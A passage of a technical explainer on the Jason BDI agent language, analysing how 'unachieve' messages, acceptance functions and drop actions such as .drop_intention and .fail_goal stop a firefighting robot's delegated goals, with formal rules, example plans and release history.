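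Alternatively, r1 may have a plan for `-!g` whose context does not currently hold. Under the 2007 rules, the interpreter then discards the event, and the request is lost. The revised rule of 2010 puts a goal-deletion event back among the waiting events, so r1 can try to handle it again in a later cycle.

### The fire without a stop plan and with one

In the first run, r1 has only the plans from the earlier example, none of which has the trigger `-!douse(S)`. The commander sends `unachieve` with the content `douse(south)` while r1 is driving to the south side, and r1's designer has made SocAcc accept the message.

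| Rule | What changes in r1 |
|---|---|
| MsgExchg | The message arrives in the inbox |
| Unachieve | The message leaves the inbox, and ⟨-!douse(south), ⊤⟩ joins the events |
| SelEv₁ | The interpreter takes the event out of the set in order to handle it |
| Rel₂ | No plan has a matching trigger, so the interpreter discards the event |
| SelEv₂ | No events are left, and the interpreter turns to the intentions |

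r1 arrives, opens the valve, puts out the fire and closes the valve. The commander hears nothing. The trace would be the same if r1 had already been spraying when the message came. At least r1 gets to the last line of its plan, so it does not leave the water running, as a robot that simply deleted its intention would.

For the second run, the programmer adds a plan:

```
-!douse(S) : valve(S,V)
   <- .drop_intention(douse(S));
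      close(V);
      .send(commander, tell, stopped(S)).
```

The first three steps are as before. This time the interpreter finds a relevant plan, checks that r1 believes there is a valve on the south side, and starts a new stack, because the event came with an empty intention:

```
Stack 3  only    -!douse(south)
                 still to do: .drop_intention(douse(south));
                              close(v3);
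                              .send(commander,tell,stopped(south))
```

For a moment r1 has one intention to put out the fire and another to stop doing so. The intention selection function decides which runs next, so r1 may take another step towards dousing the fire before the stop plan runs. The stop plan therefore drops the goal before it closes the valve. If it closed the valve first, r1 might do so while the valve was still shut, which has no effect, then arrive, open it from stack 1, and only then drop the goal, leaving the water running. The stop plan has its own stack, so removing stack 1 does not remove the line that closes the valve.

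Under the 2007 rules, however, the first line has no effect on r1's intentions. The semantics has no special rule for `.drop_intention`, so under the general rule for actions the interpreter would pass it on for execution, like driving or spraying, and leave stack 1 in place. A robot that was still on its way would report that it had stopped, then arrive, open the valve and start spraying. In Jason, the interpreter itself drops the intention, so the report is true about the goal, but the robot may still finish its drive to the south side because the plan has no command to halt the motors.

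Asking r2 to drop the goal of bringing the hose takes another line, `.send(r2, unachieve, bring(hose,S))`. Whether r2 then puts the hose away depends on its acceptance function and on whether its plan library has a plan for `-!bring(hose,S)`.

### A stop request that overtakes the order

S_M has to select the message before any of this happens. Moving stop requests to the front of the inbox shortens the wait but also creates a risk.

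In the semantics the inbox is a set, and a message has an identifier but no time of arrival. If the commander orders r1 to the fire and immediately withdraws the order, both messages can be in the inbox together. If S_M always prefers `unachieve`, r1 processes the withdrawal first and finds no goal to drop. In the next cycle it processes the `achieve` and sets off for the fire, even though the commander sent the withdrawal last.

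Events are also kept in a set, so the same reversal can occur one step later if r1 processes both messages in order but then handles `-!douse(south)` before `+!douse(south)`. An interpreter that keeps messages and events in queues avoids both problems, but only if the programmer doesn't change their order. To give stop requests priority safely, the programmer would need a selection function that also brings forward any earlier achieve request from the same sender, or a stop plan that leaves a note for r1 to check before it takes up the goal.

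Vieira and colleagues give advice on the message selection function S_M only for questions. They think an agent should select a question when it is not too busy to answer, because a reply may require searching the whole plan library. By that reasoning, an agent should select an unachieve message early, since processing one only adds an event.

### Who may start a goal and who may stop it

Vieira and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving an `achieve` message would use SocAcc to check whether the sender has enough social power over it, or whether it wishes to act altruistically towards the sender. A firefighting robot, for example, would probably consider the sender's rank. For a `tell` message, the agent would check whether the sender is a relevant source, and they think similar interpretations are easy to derive for other messages. The power check applies easily to `unachieve`. Altruism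 is harder to apply, because r1 can do a stranger a favour by taking on a task, but abandoning a task at a stranger's request may harm whoever assigned it.

They compare SocAcc to a step in an older theory. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts*, model a speaker who plans utterances as a way of getting things done. In their model a request does not make the hearer want anything. Its effect is that the hearer believes the speaker wants the act, and a separate step, CAUSE-TO-WANT, leads from there to the hearer's wanting it too:

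```
REQUEST          effect:        H believes that S believes that S wants the act
CAUSE-TO-WANT    precondition:  H believes that S believes that S wants the act
                 effect:        H believes that H wants the act
```

Cohen and Perrault admit that this trivialises persuasion, since knowing what the speaker wants is enough to make the hearer want it. They later add that the hearer must believe it can do the act. Keeping CAUSE-TO-WANT as a separate step allows the hearer to refuse. SocAcc also comes between a message and its intended effect, but the receiver runs it, whereas CAUSE-TO-WANT is part of the speaker's plan. The comparison fits `achieve` well, because acceptance gives r1 the desire. For `unachieve`, the corresponding step would make r1 stop wanting to continue once it knows that the commander wants it to stop, but acceptance alone does not do this.

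Because the performative is one of SocAcc's arguments, r1 can treat a sender's orders and withdrawals differently. There are four possibilities for messages from the commander about `douse(south)`:

| `achieve` | `unachieve` | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | Send r1 to the fire and ask it to stop |
| accept | reject | Send r1 to the fire, with no way to call it off by message |
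| reject | accept | Ask r1 to stop work that somebody else ordered |
| reject | reject | Neither |

A designer might choose the second row deliberately, perhaps because r1 is keeping an escape route clear and stopping halfway would be worse than never starting, or because an impostor might send stop requests in the commander's name. But the second row also results from writing a condition for `achieve` and returning false for everything else. The commander's order is then irrevocable, much like one that a KQML sender marks `permanent`, except that the commander did not choose this and may not know it.

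The third row suits a safety officer, who should be able to halt any robot but not to assign tasks. But the officer can then end the commander's task, and no rule makes r1 report this to the commander.

It is hard to express the natural policy that only the agent that gave r1 a goal may withdraw it. SocAcc takes the sender, the performative and the content, but not who ordered the goal, and the Achieve rule does not record this either. In principle, SocAcc also does not change while the agent runs. If the commander and a deputy may both send r1 to fires and both may call it off, the deputy can therefore cancel the commander's order. The content argument lets r1 protect its patrol by rejecting every `unachieve` for `patrol`. This helps less with `reach(south)`, which serves both the patrol and the firefighting.

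Vieira and colleagues recommend source annotations for finer judgements of trust and power, but their rule for `unachieve` adds none, so a plan cannot check the sender later. SocAcc is therefore the only place in the formal semantics where r1 can take into account who is asking it to stop.

When SocAcc returns false, a single rule applies to all performatives:

```
NotSocAcc
   when   S_M(M_In) = ⟨mid, id, ilf, Bs⟩
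   and    SocAcc(id, ilf, Bs) is false
   then   M_In loses the message
          s goes from ProcMsg to SelEv
```

Here ilf is the performative and Bs the content. The message leaves the inbox, and r1 puts no refusal in its outbox. The commander cannot tell a rejected message from one that is still waiting, or from one that r1 accepted but had no plan for. The programmer cannot write a plan to send the refusal either, because the rule posts no event that could trigger the plan. To send a refusal, a robot has to accept the message first and then decline in a plan.

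### The argument about autonomy

Vieira and colleagues argue that an agent can still be autonomous even if it adopts whatever goals pass a filter, because what it does after accepting a message depends entirely on the plans in its library. One plan might take up the goal, another might drop it at once, and a third might tell the sender that r1 has noted the order but cannot adopt it. The conditions in the plans' contexts determine which one the agent uses. The programmer is therefore responsible for how obedient or self-interested the agent is, and they acknowledge that this is much harder in open systems, where other agents cannot be trusted.

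This reply is convincing for `achieve`. If r1 has no plan for an order, it does nothing new, which is a reasonable default for an agent that is supposed to keep some independence. But if r1 has no plan for an `unachieve` request, it continues with what it was doing. The principal then loses control of the task because the programmer left out a plan, even if r1 has no reason to continue.

Other agents can also change an agent's plan library while it runs, using `tell-how` to add plans and `untell-how` to delete them. Vieira and colleagues note that whether these messages take effect depends on SocAcc alone. If r1 has no stop plan, the commander can send it one with `tell-how` and then send the `unachieve`. But anyone whose `untell-how` messages r1 accepts can delete the stop plan, after which r1 will accept stop requests and ignore them. Deleting the plan for `+!douse(S)` would not make r1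 stop, because an intention contains its own copy of each plan that r1 has begun. An agent's designer should probably be at least as strict about who may edit its plans as about who may give it goals.

### After the commander calls off a task

The plans that Vieira and colleagues wrote for feedback on a delegated goal go wrong on the sender's side if one adds an `unachieve` without changing anything else. Shortened, and with the variables renamed, the commander's plans are:

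```
+needDoneBy(Task,Robot) : not delegatedTo(Task,Robot)
   <- +delegatedTo(Task,Robot);
      .send(Robot, achieve, doAndFeedbackTo(Task,me)).

+needDoneBy(Task,Robot)
   : agreedToDo(Task)[Robot] & not finishedDoing(Task)[Robot]
   <- .send(Robot, tell, shouldHaveFinished(Task)).

+finishedDoing(Task)[Robot]
   <- -delegatedTo(Task,Robot);  -agreedToDo(Task)[Robot].
```

When the commander first sees the need for a task, it delegates the task and makes a note. If it sees the need again when the robot has agreed but not yet finished, it puts pressure on the robot. When the robot reports success, the commander deletes its notes.

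Suppose the commander calls r1 off and r1 stops. r1 never reports that it has finished, so the commander keeps both notes. An hour later the fire flares up again. The first plan does not apply, because the commander still believes that it has delegated the task. The second plan applies, so the commander tells r1 that it should have finished by now. But r1 has dropped the goal and is patrolling, and it will receive no new order. To avoid this, the commander has to delete its notes when r1 confirms that it has stopped, but the original example does not include such a confirmation.

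The content of the stop request also matters, because the stop plan shown earlier responds only to `douse(south)`. The commander sent `doAndFeedbackTo(douse(south),commander)`, and r1 took up `douse(south)` as part of that goal. If the commander withdraws exactly what it sent, the resulting event won't trigger the stop plan, and r1 will behave as it did in the first run.

### What a proof of stopping would need

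A formal semantics lets people prove properties of programs. Vieira and colleagues prove one, that two agents with suitable plans can reach a shared belief. The proof requires that SocAcc accept the messages and that the selection functions be fair, meaning that the agents eventually select every event and every intention. For messages, the proof has the receiver process each one at the start of its next cycle instead of assuming fair selection. They note that the result holds in every run only if no other plan interferes, for instance by deleting the belief.

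A similar result for a stop request would need fairness for messages too, along with a stop plan whose context holds when r1 handles the event, a formal rule for the drop, and no other plan that takes the goal up again. Their theorem is that something eventually becomes true. The direct counterpart, that r1 eventually does not intend `douse(south)`, would be too weak, because it also holds for the robot in the first run, which ignored the commander and had no intention left because it had put out the fire. A useful theorem would have to limit what r1 may do before then, for example by allowing it no further action from the old stack once it has accepted the message. The stop plan above does not meet even that condition, since r1 can take another step towards the fire before the plan's first line runs.

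## What Jason's drop actions remove from an agent

The stop plan in the last example uses `.drop_intention`. Bordini and Hübner's 2010 rules define this action together with `.drop_desire`, `.succeed_goal` and `.fail_goal`. `.drop_intention` and `.drop_desire` remove every stack that contains a plan for the named goal, so the agent also loses any larger task the goal was part of. `.succeed_goal` ends the goal as a success and `.fail_goal` ends it as a failure, and in both cases the agent keeps some or all of the stack.

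### The rules for dropping

When r1 comes to a drop action in a plan, the interpreter adds a pair to C_A, the actions under way. The pair consists of the drop action and the intention i that called it. The interpreter then tries the special rules for internal actions before the general rule for actions. In words, the two drop rules are:

```
.drop_desire(G), called from intention i
   C_A   loses the call itself
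         and every ⟨b, j⟩ with Gθ in agls(j)
   C_I   loses every j it held before the call with Gθ in agls(j)
         and gains i, moved on past the call
   C_E   loses every ⟨e, j⟩ with Gθ in agls(j)
         and every ⟨+!Gθ, k⟩

.drop_intention(G), called from intention i
   the same, except that C_E keeps ⟨+!Gθ, k⟩
   if Gθ is not in agls(k)
```

Here θ is a substitution, an assignment of values to variables, that makes G identical to one of the agent's goals. If r1 calls `.drop_intention(douse(S))` without a value for S, the rule sets S to one fire, say `south`, and removes only the stacks for that fire. Neither rule posts a failure event, so no recovery plan runs.

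The rules differ only for a goal that is still waiting for a plan. Suppose r1's patrol has just come to `!reach(south)`. The interpreter has posted the event `+!reach(south)` with the patrol's stack inside it, but has not yet chosen a plan, so agls returns only `patrol` for the stack. Calling `.drop_intention(reach(south))` therefore has no effect, and in a later cycle the interpreter picks a plan and r1 drives south. Calling `.drop_desire(reach(south))` removes the event and the patrol with it. For a stop request, `.drop_desire` is safer because the sender cannot know which cycle the receiver is in. Jason's message-handling plans determine which of the two actions an `unachieve` message calls.

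### Losing the patrol

While r1 is on its way to the fire, both of its stacks contain a plan for reaching the south side:

```
agls(stack 1) = {reach(south), douse(south)}
agls(stack 2) = {reach(south), patrol}
```

Both stacks are waiting for a drive command to finish, so both are in C_A. If r1 now runs `.drop_intention(reach(south))`, the rule finds the goal in each stack and removes both stacks. r1 stops fighting the fire and also stops patrolling, a goal it had before the commander sent any order. The patrol repeats because each round ends with `!patrol`. That step was removed with the stack, so r1 won't resume the patrol unless something gives it the goal again.

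Once the valve is open, the same call has almost the opposite effect, because r1 has finished `reach(south)` in stack 1 and only the patrol still contains it.

| Goal dropped | r1 on the way | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| `reach(south)` | Firefighting and patrol both go | Only the patrol goes, and r1 keeps fighting the fire |
| `douse(south)` | Firefighting goes, patrol stays | Firefighting goes, patrol stays, valve stays open |
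| `patrol` | Patrol goes | Patrol goes |

Source annotations can't distinguish the two stacks, because both instances of `reach(south)` have the source `self`. The commander can be more precise by naming the goal at the bottom of the stack, which here is the goal it sent. It would be risky to let other agents withdraw a goal that r1 uses as a step in several tasks.

It is hard to remove less than the whole stack without deciding what happens to the parent goal. The plan for `douse(south)` has halted at `!reach(south)` and is waiting for that subgoal to end. If the interpreter removed only the upper plan, it would have to let the lower one continue as though r1 had arrived, treat it as having failed, or leave it waiting forever. Under both the formal rule and the current reference page, Jason's *Class drop_intention*, `.drop_intention` removes intentions, which are whole stacks. Williams,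 in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Lecture 24*, describes it as removing the plans whose trigger matches the goal, which a student might misread as meaning that the parent survives.

### Ending a goal as a success or a failure

`.succeed_goal` and `.fail_goal` began as a single action with a true-or-false argument. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge introduced it in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, with `.dropGoal(g,true)` for an agent that discovers it has already achieved g and `.dropGoal(g,false)` for one that discovers g has become impossible. Neither applies when a commander changes their mind, since the fire is still burning and r1 could still put it out. The drop actions don't mark the goal as achieved or impossible, so they suit a goal that somebody has stopped wanting.

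The 2010 rules for the later pair look for a particular shape of stack, written here from bottom to top:

```
For every stack j with Gθ in agls(j), of the form
   lower plans  |  te : ct <- !G; h  |  plan for G  |  plans above

.succeed_goal(G)    j becomes   lower plans  |  te : ct <- h

.fail_goal(G)       if te is +!p          C_E gains ⟨-!p, j⟩
                    if te is not a goal   the agent loses j
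```

The second plan in this form is the parent, which asked for G in its body. Its trigger is te, its context is ct, and h is what it still has to do afterwards. With `.succeed_goal`, the interpreter takes away the plan for G and everything above it, and the parent continues with h. With `.fail_goal`, it treats the parent as having failed and posts a goal-deletion event for the parent's goal p. If a recovery plan exists, it goes on top of the stack, and the failed plans stay underneath until it finishes. Bordini and Hübner keep them there so that a programmer can inspect what went wrong. (The rule treats a parent that was answering a query in the same way as one that was pursuing an achievement goal.)

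| Action | What the rule removes | Failure event | Does the parent plan continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.drop_desire(G)` | Every stack with a plan for G, and every waiting event for G with the stack inside it | None | No, it goes too |
| `.drop_intention(G)` | Every stack with a plan for G | None | No, it goes too |
| `.succeed_goal(G)` | The plan for G and the plans above it | None | Yes, from the step after G |
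| `.fail_goal(G)` | Nothing at first, if the parent was pursuing a goal; otherwise the whole stack | Yes, for the parent's goal | No, a recovery plan may take over |

If r1 runs `.succeed_goal(reach(south))` on its way to the fire, the patrol skips the south side and begins its next round, which may be what the commander wants. But the firefighting plan also continues, and its next step is to open a valve that r1 has not reached. If r1 runs `.fail_goal(reach(south))` instead, the rule produces the events `-!douse(south)` and `-!patrol`. Each action affects both stacks in the same way, so if the request names only `reach(south)`, none of them lets r1 abandon the trip to the fire and continue its patrol.

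The current interpreter posts a different event from the one in the 2010 rule. According to Jason's *Class fail_goal*, the action generates `-!G`, as if a plan for G itself had failed. Failing `reach(south)` therefore generates `-!reach(south)`, which does not match a clean-up plan written for `-!douse(S)`. A programmer who worked from the 2010 paper might attach the clean-up plan to the wrong goal.

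The two rules as printed also don't cover a goal at the bottom of a stack. Both require a parent plan with `!G` in its body, and `douse(south)` has no parent plan because it arrived in a message. Taken literally, the rules mean that `.succeed_goal(douse(south))` and `.fail_goal(douse(south))` don't affect the firefighting. The current documentation for `.fail_goal`, by contrast, covers any plan with the trigger `+!G` in any intention.

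The printed rules also contain smaller errors. The `.succeed_goal` rule puts the shortened stack exactly where the old one was, so r1's firefighting plan would still be paired with the drive command it no longer needs. The `.fail_goal` rule copies the stack into the new event without removing the original. The accompanying text makes the intended behaviour clear enough, but anyone basing a proof on the printed rules would have to correct them first.

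### An open valve and a hose on its way

Suppose r1 has opened the valve and begun to spray when another of its plans runs `.drop_intention(douse(south))`. The rule removes stack 1 from C_A, along with the unfinished body, `spray(south); close(v3)`. r1 no longer has any goal or plan that involves the valve. The hardware finishes spraying and then starts the patrol's delayed drive command, so r1 may drive off with the water still running.

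The drop rules don't change the agent's beliefs either. r1 still believes that v3 is on the south side, which is useful if another plan needs to close it. But if the firefighting plan had added a note such as `busy(south)` and was going to delete it in its last line, the note would stay. Other plans might then avoid the south side because of a task that r1 has abandoned.

The second robot continues to fetch the hose, because the rules search only r1's circumstance. r1 also cannot work out whom to inform, because the only trace of the request in its plans was the line that sent the message, and r1 had already executed that line. Unless the programmer had r1 record its requests to other agents, the stop plan has to name r2 and the hose explicitly.

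Since version 2.4, released in 2019, Jason has let programmers set a delay for shutting down an agent or the whole system. During a system shutdown, agents also receive a signal with the time remaining. The drop actions provide no such delay before removing an intention.

A drop can also interrupt clean-up that has already begun. Suppose the water pressure fails while r1 is spraying, and the interpreter puts a recovery plan for `-!douse(south)`, which closes the valve, on top of stack 1. The failed plan for `+!douse(south)` is still underneath, so agls still finds `douse(south)` in the stack. If r1 accepts a stop request and a different intention drops the goal, the drop removes the recovery plan with the rest.

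The stop plan from the earlier example has a related problem, because the interpreter also uses it when `douse(south)` fails. The plan then runs on top of stack 1, which contains the goal it is about to drop. Under the 2010 rule, the calling intention survives because it was taken from C_A, and the rule subtracts only from what was in C_I before the call. The caller then returns to C_I and goes on to close the valve. Jason's interpreter seems to behave differently. According to Jason's documentation, the method behind `.drop_intention` indicates whether the current intention was among those it dropped, so it can evidently remove the caller, in which case the line that closes the valve would never run.

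A programmer can avoid this by writing a separate plan for failures. Since version 1.2 (2009), the interpreter has annotated every failure event with the kind of error, such as `action_failed`, so a plan with the trigger `-!douse(S)[error(E)]` matches only failures. It should come before the general stop plan, because the default selection function described in the 2007 manual by Bordini and Hübner takes the first plan that applies. The failure plan can close the valve at once, since the failed firefighting plan underneath it will not open the valve again.

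### Stacks and motors that the rules do not reach

Like the 2010 definition of intending, the drop rules do not search the separate set of intentions waiting for another agent's answer. Suppose r1's firefighting plan asked r2 whether the hose was ready and waited for the reply. If one combined the two sets of rules unchanged, a drop during the wait would miss this intention. r2's answer would then put it back among the runnable intentions, and r1 would go on fighting the fire. Until that answer arrived, testing whether r1 still intended `douse(south)` would not reveal the problem.

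The interpreter has closed this gap. Jason's *Class Circumstance* lists methods for removing an intention from the collections of pending actions (PA) and other pending intentions (PI). According to the documentation, `.drop_intention` and `.fail_goal` also apply to suspended intentions, and the page for `.fail_goal` mentions PA and PI explicitly. Both actions should therefore also remove an intention that is waiting for an answer.

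A drop does not stop a physical action that has already begun. In the 2010 semantics, putting an action in C_A tells the hardware to perform it, and a function called `execute` later returns true or false. The drop rules delete the entry in C_A but do not tell the hardware to stop.

The interpreter still has to handle the feedback that arrives when r1 reaches the south side. A change to its source code by the developer account jomifred (2016) shows how. When feedback arrives, the interpreter looks for the intention's number in PA. If the number is missing, it treats the intention as dropped and does not put it back among the runnable ones. Without this check, r1 would resume the dropped plan on arrival and open the valve.

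A drop produces no failure event, but the interpreter can still report it to listeners, which are pieces of Java code that run when something changes in the agent. An earlier change, by jomifred (2015), made the interpreter notify listeners when it removes an event that contains an intention. A programmer could use a listener to log every dropped goal or to tell the commander about it. A decision about valves fits more naturally in the agent's own plans, though, because they can use its beliefs.

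### Testing for the goal one cycle later

Bordini and Hübner write that their semantics makes it possible to prove, for example, that `.desire(G)` must fail if the agent executes it in the reasoning cycle immediately after `.drop_desire(G)`. They call the proof easy but do not give it. This property would be a useful minimum guarantee for a stop request, because a stop plan could drop the goal, check that it was gone and only then report to the commander.

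It does not hold if a new order arrives in between. Suppose the commander calls r1 off, and a deputy who doesn't know this sends r1 to the same fire. The stop plan drops the goal in cycle n and tests for it in cycle n + 1:

| Cycle | Step | What happens in r1 |
|---|---|---|
| n | Actions | `.drop_desire(douse(south))` removes every stack and waiting event for the goal |
| n + 1 | Messages | r1 accepts the deputy's `achieve`, and ⟨+!douse(south), ⊤⟩ joins C_E |
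| n + 1 | Events | The interpreter starts a new stack for this event, or handles another event and leaves this one waiting |
| n + 1 | Intentions | The stop plan runs `.desire(douse(south))`, which succeeds |

The test succeeds whichever event the interpreter handles, because a desire can be either a waiting goal event or a goal in a stack. This assumes that r1 has a plan it can use, which it does because it knows of a valve on the south side. The definition of `.desire` in the current Jason documentation gives the same result.

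The 2010 semantics has no step for receiving messages, so the example arguably falls outside the system about which the claim was made. But the rules as printed also allow a counterexample without messages. A plan for `+!douse(S)` might contain `.drop_desire(douse(S))` followed by `.desire(douse(S))`. The drop rule does not remove the intention that called it, so that intention still contains `douse(south)` and the test succeeds in the next cycle. The property can probably be proved if we also require that the calling intention does not contain a plan for G and that the agent accepts no new request for G before the test.

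The first of these conditions fixes an oversight in the rule. The second follows from how dropping works. A drop action removes the goals that match at that moment and keeps no record of it, so r1 will take up the same goal again as soon as anyone whose orders it accepts asks for it. That is right if the commander has changed its mind twice, but less desirable if the new order comes from a deputy who has not heard about the first change of mind, or if r1's own plans restart the goal after a failure. An agent that is supposed to stay away from the fire needs a belief that it should, and its plans have to check for that belief.

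### Changes to the drop actions since 2006

The effect of a drop has depended on the version of Jason. The release notes, Jason (2024), record these changes:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9.3 | October 2006 | Adds `dropGoal`, the forerunner of `.succeed_goal` and `.fail_goal` |
| 0.9.5 | March 2007 | `.drop_desire` no longer produces events and only removes the waiting event; `.succeed_goal` and `.fail_goal` replace `.dropGoal` |
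| 0.9.6 | May 2007 | `.drop_desire` also removes the related intentions; adds `.drop_event` |
| 1.1.2 | July 2008 | Fixes a fault in how `.drop_desire` removed waiting goals when annotations were used |
| 1.3 | April 2009 | Fixes a fault that let some intentions survive a drop that ran concurrently with `.wait` |
| 1.3.1 | September 2009 | Fixes `.succeed_goal` for an intention that applies it to itself |
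| 1.3.4 | November 2010 | Fixes `.succeed_goal` where several goals match |
| 2.3 | October 2018 | Adds `.drop_future_intention` |

For two months in 2007, `.drop_desire` worked only on goals for which the agent had not yet chosen a plan. A robot that ran it on the way to a fire would have kept going. The May 2007 version gave `.drop_desire` its present meaning and moved the narrower behavior to `.drop_event`. According to Jason's *Class drop_event*, that action removes a goal from the set of events and does not change the set of intentions. This is safe for a new order, because its event contains no stack. But if the goal is a subgoal waiting for a plan, the event contains the parent's stack, so removing the event would also remove the parent.

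The annotation fault matters for stop requests because a goal that arrives by message always has an annotation naming its sender. The previous release, from April 2008, had begun to add `source(self)` to goals without a source, so every goal then had at least one annotation. That change may have revealed the fault, although the release notes don't give its cause.

The `.wait` fault in Jason's implementation is similar to the gap in the formal rules. `.wait` suspends an intention for a set time or until something happens. If r1's plan was waiting three seconds for the water pressure to build up and another intention dropped the goal in that time, the waiting intention could survive in versions before 1.3 and carry on with its next step. According to the release note, the fault occurred only in some concurrent executions, so a programmer might have tested the stop plan many times without seeing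 it.

The 2015 source code can also match more goals than the formal 2010 rule. `.drop_desire` checks each waiting event with a fresh copy of the current variable values, so a match with one event does not restrict the next. If S has no value, `.drop_desire(douse(S))` removes the waiting goals for every fire, whereas the 2010 rule picks just one. A stop plan that doesn't specify the fire could therefore cancel all the new orders at once.

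The notes for versions 3.0 to 3.3 list no further change to the drop actions, though 3.1 and 3.2 include bug fixes that the notes don't itemise.

The newest action, `.drop_future_intention`, handles goals that come later in a plan and that the agent has not started to pursue. Suppose r1 is still patrolling the north side when it decides to stay away from the south. Its patrol plan has `!reach(south)` later in its body, but agls reads only the triggers of plans, here `reach(north)` and `patrol`. Neither `.drop_intention(reach(south))` nor `.drop_desire(reach(south))` therefore has any effect, and r1 drives south some minutes later. `.drop_future_intention(reach(south))` finds the line and removes the whole intention, which also ends the patrol of the north side.

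The action `.drop_future_intention` looks ahead only within plans that the agent has already begun, according to Jason's *Class drop_future_intention*. If a plan in one of r1's stacks still has `!douse(south)` to come, the action does not find `reach(south)`, even though r1's only plan for dousing a fire starts by driving to it. The documentation mentions searching possible later plans as something to consider. That would require guessing which plan the interpreter will choose, which depends on what r1 believes at that point.

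## How a Jason agent accepts, refuses or reinterprets an unachieve message

In the formal semantics, an accepted `unachieve` becomes the event `-!douse(south)`, and a robot without a plan for this event keeps fighting the fire. Jason's interpreter instead gives r1 the goal of processing the message, and Jason comes with default plans for such goals. This means r1 can stop even if its programmer didn't anticipate stop requests, and a programmer who wants a different response can write another plan.

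### From the inbox to a plan

Williams, in *Communication in Jason*, starts on the receiver's side with a method called `checkMail`, which receives incoming messages. The interpreter then takes the commander's message through these steps:

1. The method `selectMessage` picks the message from a queue.
2. The method `socAcc`, Jason's version of the acceptance function, returns true or false for it.
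3. If the answer is true, the interpreter posts the event `+!kqml_received(commander, unachieve, douse(south), m1)`, where m1 is the message's identifier.
4. The interpreter looks for a plan with a matching trigger, as it does for any other goal, and starts a new stack.
5. When that stack gets its turn, the plan drops `douse(south)`.

Dropping a goal posts no failure event, so the interpreter never creates `-!douse(south)`. The stop plan from the earlier example would not run, because that event is its trigger. r1 would lose the goal and might leave the valve open, even though its programmer had written a plan to close it. In Jason, the stop plan's steps belong in a plan for `+!kqml_received`.

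Since version 1.3.8 (2012), the interpreter has skipped the default plans for `tell` and `achieve` messages unless the user has customised those plans or is running the system in debug mode. The release notes (Jason, 2024) give performance as the reason and do not mention `unachieve`. An `achieve` message can therefore become a goal as soon as r1 accepts it, whereas an `unachieve` message still needs a plan and a turn to run.

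### What the default plan matches

The default plans are in a file called `kqmlPlans.asl`. The guide to performatives in Jason's documentation describes the result for `unachieve` but does not print the plan. In its example, agent b sends `unachieve` with the content `g(10)`, and agent a drops the goal `!g(10)[source(b)]`. Either of these two plans would do that:

```
Version 1
+!kqml_received(Sender, unachieve, Content, MsgId)
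   <- .drop_desire(Content).

Version 2
+!kqml_received(Sender, unachieve, Content, MsgId)
   <- .add_annot(Content, source(Sender), Own);
      .drop_desire(Own).
```

Both versions use the same trigger, which fixes the performative and leaves the sender, content and identifier as variables, so the plan handles an `unachieve` from anyone. Version 1 passes the content to `.drop_desire` unchanged, while version 2 first attaches the sender's name. Jason's *Class add_annot* gives an example in which adding `source(jomi)` to `a` produces `a[source(jomi)]`. Similarly, the commander's `douse(south)` becomes `douse(south)[source(commander)]`.

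The two versions behave the same in the guide's example, because the only goal in it came from the agent that withdraws it. They differ when someone else also wants the goal achieved. In the 2015 source code by jomifred, `.drop_desire` puts its argument first when comparing it with a waiting goal, so the argument is the pattern. Under Jason's subset rule for annotations, Version 1 therefore matches the goal from any source, while Version 2 matches only the commander's.

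The order of the two terms affects whether they match. Until jomifred corrected it in May 2008, the `.desire` test compared them the other way round, so a query for `patrol` failed to match `patrol[source(self)]` because the goal had an annotation that the query lacked. The same change added `source(self)` to the goals an agent starts with, so r1's own goals have a source too.

Suppose r1 has its own patrol and is on its way to the south side, where both the commander and a deputy have ordered it to put out the fire. The two versions of the plan would then have these effects:

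| Request | Version 1 drops | Version 2 drops |
|---|---|---|
| Commander withdraws `douse(south)` | Both orders | The commander's order |
| r2 withdraws `douse(south)` | Both orders | Nothing |
| Commander withdraws `patrol` | r1's own patrol | Nothing |
| Commander withdraws `reach(south)` | Every task that includes the trip | Nothing |
| Commander withdraws `douse(south)[source(deputy)]` | The deputy's order | Nothing |

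In the last row, Version 2 produces a pattern with two sources, the deputy and the commander, and no goal has both. Writing the commander's name into its message would not let r2 bypass the rule either.

Version 1 lets any accepted sender stop any goal it can name, including goals that r1 set for itself. This is convenient for a safety officer but risky when the agents serve different owners. Version 2 lets only whoever gave an order withdraw it, so if the commander's program crashes, nobody else can use `unachieve` to make r1 drop the goal. The documentation fits both versions, so a programmer who depends on either behaviour has to check the copy of `kqmlPlans.asl` that came with their release or write the rule into their own plan.

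Including the requester's name as an argument of the goal also helps. For example, in a demonstration program that jomifred edited in 2009, the agent bob asks maria to unachieve `hello(bob)`. If every order names its requester like this, two requesters' goals differ even under Version 1, so neither requester will cancel the other's goal by accident. Deliberate cancellation is still possible, since anyone can write bob's name.

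r1 can also send `unachieve` to itself. Since version 1.3 (2009), the sender of such a message has been `self` instead of the agent's name. Under Version 2, r1 could therefore withdraw its own patrol, whose source is `self`. In earlier releases, the pattern would have contained `source(r1)` and matched nothing.

### Refusing a message in Java

`socAcc` is an ordinary Java method, and a programmer can replace it in a subclass of `Agent`. This version accepts stop requests only from the commander:

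```
public class FireRobot extends Agent {
    public boolean socAcc(Message m) {
        if (m.getIlForce().equals("unachieve"))
            return m.getSender().equals("commander");
        return true;
    }
}
```

`getIlForce` returns the performative. The 2007 manual by Bordini and Hübner lists trust functions among the parts of an agent that programmers can customise in Java.

The method can use more information than the SocAcc of the formal semantics. Jason's *Class Agent* also lists `believes`, which looks up a belief, and `getTS`, which gives access to the running interpreter. A subclass could therefore accept a stop request from any agent that r1 currently believes to be its superior, or check who ordered the goal. The second check would take a few lines of Java and implement the policy that only the requester may withdraw a goal, which was hard to express in the formal semantics.

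As in the formal semantics, no plan can answer a message that `socAcc` rejects. The Java code could send a reply, but that would split the agent's policy between two languages, and someone reading r1's plans would not see why some requests have no effect. `socAcc` seems better suited to senders whom r1 should ignore altogether.

### Plans that take precedence

The interpreter loads the default plans at the end of the agent's plan library, as a 2015 change by jomifred shows, and by default it uses the first plan that applies. A plan in r1's own program therefore takes precedence over the default. These two plans obey the original requester and refuse everyone else:

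```
+!kqml_received(Ag, unachieve, G, _)
   : .desire(G[source(Ag)])
   <- .drop_desire(G[source(Ag)]);
      .send(Ag, tell, dropped(G)).

+!kqml_received(Ag, unachieve, G, _)
   <- .send(Ag, tell, refused(unachieve(G))).
```

`G[source(Ag)]` annotates the goal G stands for with the sender's name. If r1 has a goal with that annotation, it drops the goal and confirms. Otherwise the first plan's context fails and the second plan sends a refusal.

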